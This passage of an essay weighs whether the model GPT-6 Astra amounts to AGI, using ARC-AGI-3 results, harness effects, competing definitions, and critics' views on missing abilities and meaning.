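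OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported the same effect with an earlier model. The harness used at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

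Both of Astra's scores are legitimate, but they measure different things. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and it thinks a future AGI should be able to decide for itself what to write down. The adapter shows what Astra can do with the memory features OpenAI designed for it. People keep their thoughts between moves too, so the adapter seems the fairer comparison with a person. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises a widely circulated comparison of Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent. Sol had used the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7 per cent. TNW adds that Nvidia built a harness with which Claude Opus 5 cleared every level, after scoring 30.2 per cent without it.

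With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize as saying that the model had effectively reached human parity on the benchmark. The foundation still doesn't call Astra AGI, and it said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not be proof. The games are also much simpler than ordinary life, because each has fixed rules, a definite goal and no chance events. On a hospital ward, the same treatment may not have the same effect twice, and there may be none that works.

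Astra's notes are also relevant to the question of meaning, because in one game it invented its own shorthand. It wrote "retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" for changes to two coloured mechanisms and "14+" for the button at a particular position. Nobody had used these symbols for those objects before, so Astra could not have learned what they referred to from earlier speakers. The symbols guided actions in a shared setting, as the words of Steels's robots did, although this setting was a game and the model received the images as text.

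### Older tests and newer definitions

The AGI Society compares Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. It had evidence only from earlier GPT models for Turing's game and for the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to create something that its designers can't explain from how they built it. Its list also includes the Coffee Test, in which a robot enters an unfamiliar house and makes coffee, the Robot Student Test, in which it earns a degree, and Nils Nilsson's Employment Test, which requires a machine to qualify for ordinary jobs. A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 is almost no evidence that a machine could pass the Coffee Test. The society concludes that there is no generally accepted test of AGI and that nobody has directly tested Astra on several of the proposed abilities.

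Newer definitions give different verdicts:

| Definition | What it requires | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Breadth and depth at the level we accept in people | Yes, before Astra |
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | Highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work | Not shown |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025 | The range and level of cognitive ability of a well-educated adult | No for GPT-5, which scored 57% |
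| François Chollet and ARC Prize | Acquiring any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person | ARC Prize does not claim it |
| Marcus and Brundage | Eight of ten demanding tasks | Open until the end of 2027 |

OpenAI defines AGI by the ability to do jobs, so a high score on puzzles can't satisfy its definition. The AGI Society reports that Astra scored 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench and 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam, and OpenAI's own agents still fail more than half of the research tasks that take people two to four hours. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years. This is weaker evidence against the claim that AGI is here, because firms could be slow to give a machine work it can already do.

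Dan Hendrycks and his colleagues scored AI systems on ten equally weighted areas of ability, taken from a psychological theory of human intelligence. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics but none for storing new long-term memories. The scores for each area are more informative than the total, because a system could score 90 per cent and still be unable to remember anything it learned yesterday. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so we can't infer from its result what Astra would score.

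Chollet, who created the ARC tests, defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns, not by what it already knows. Astra needed fewer moves than people did to learn a game. People bring years of experience to the game, but Astra had already trained on far more text than anyone could read. Whether it learned efficiently depends on whether we count that training.

In December 2024, Gary Marcus and former OpenAI employee Miles Brundage agreed on ten tasks for their bet. Several are things many people can do, such as following the plot of a new film, learning a new video game within hours, or writing short biographies without inventing facts. Others are specialist work, such as writing a sound legal brief, producing 10,000 lines of bug-free code, or translating mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. The last three are to produce a Pulitzer-quality book, an Oscar-quality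 screenplay and a Nobel-quality discovery. A machine that failed these three would lose even if it completed the other seven. Almost everyone would lose on the same terms, which is the double standard that Chen and colleagues object to.

### Missing abilities and missing meaning

Critics differ on what is missing. Joscha Bach and Ben Goertzel were among the researchers who promoted AGI before it became a business term. Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be smaller than today's models and would learn better from less reading. Goertzel said that Astra works faster than he does but does nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark.

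The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik sees language models as a way of passing on what people already know, more like a library than a child. In 2023 she and her colleagues asked children and language models how to draw a circle without a compass, offering a ruler, a teapot with a round base and a stove. Children usually chose the teapot. The language models of the time chose the ruler more often than the children did, though a ruler is associated with drawing but can't make a circle. Gopnik thinks children find such answers because they explore the world and learn what causes what. ARC-AGI-3 tests exploration, and Astra's score is evidence that language models can discover the rules of a new situation by experiment, at least in simple games.

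The table sorts the critics' main items by whether a test could show that a machine has them.

| What is missing | Who says so | Kind | Possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from little data and computing | Bach, Chollet | Ability | Count the examples and computation a new skill takes |
| Learning that lasts | Hendrycks and colleagues | Ability | Teach a ward's routine on Monday and check it a month later |
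| Discovering causes by exploring | Gopnik | Ability | Give the machine an unfamiliar device |
| Humanlike concepts that carry over to new cases | Mitchell | Mostly ability | Change the surface of a problem and keep its principle |
| Reliability, and doubt when evidence is poor | Quattrociocchi and colleagues | Ability | Compare the machine's confidence with its errors |
| Lasting goals of its own | Quattrociocchi and colleagues | Mixed | Interrupt a long project and see whether it resumes |
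| A creative spark | Goertzel | Mixed | Have experts judge new work without knowing who made it |
| Communicative intent | Bender | Meaning | None that the critics would accept as decisive |
| A grasp of what symbols mean | Feser | Meaning | None, by his own argument |

Several of the abilities are matters of degree, and the evidence keeps changing. Quattrociocchi and colleagues wrote that models struggle with long chains of reasoning, but the best model's time horizon roughly tripled between February and September. They gave more specific evidence about doubt, citing a study in which people often withheld judgement about a news source when the information was poor, while language models gave confident ratings even when the prompt said the evidence was uncertain. A nurse who never doubted a reading would be dangerous, so this would be a serious defect in a model that did her job, though developers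 can measure it and try to correct it.

Mitchell's item is harder to classify because "understanding" can mean an ability, which shows in behaviour, or something else. In a 2025 study, she and her colleagues gave models puzzles about simple concepts, such as "inside" or "above", and asked them to state the rule they had used. Models that matched people in accuracy still relied more often than people did on accidental features of the puzzle. Such a model should fail when those features change, so a new puzzle can expose the problem. If a model passed every such variation and somebody still said that it lacked the concept "inside", the complaint would no longer be about an ability.

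Bender's octopus argument contains one claim about what language models can do and another about whether they intend to communicate. Later models have exceeded the limits described in the first claim, but no answer, however useful, would show intent to someone who thinks a machine can produce answers without it.

Goals can be divided in the same way. A hospital could check whether a program keeps monitoring a patient through a week of interruptions and calls a doctor when her fever returns. But the week's records wouldn't show whether the program wanted her to get better.
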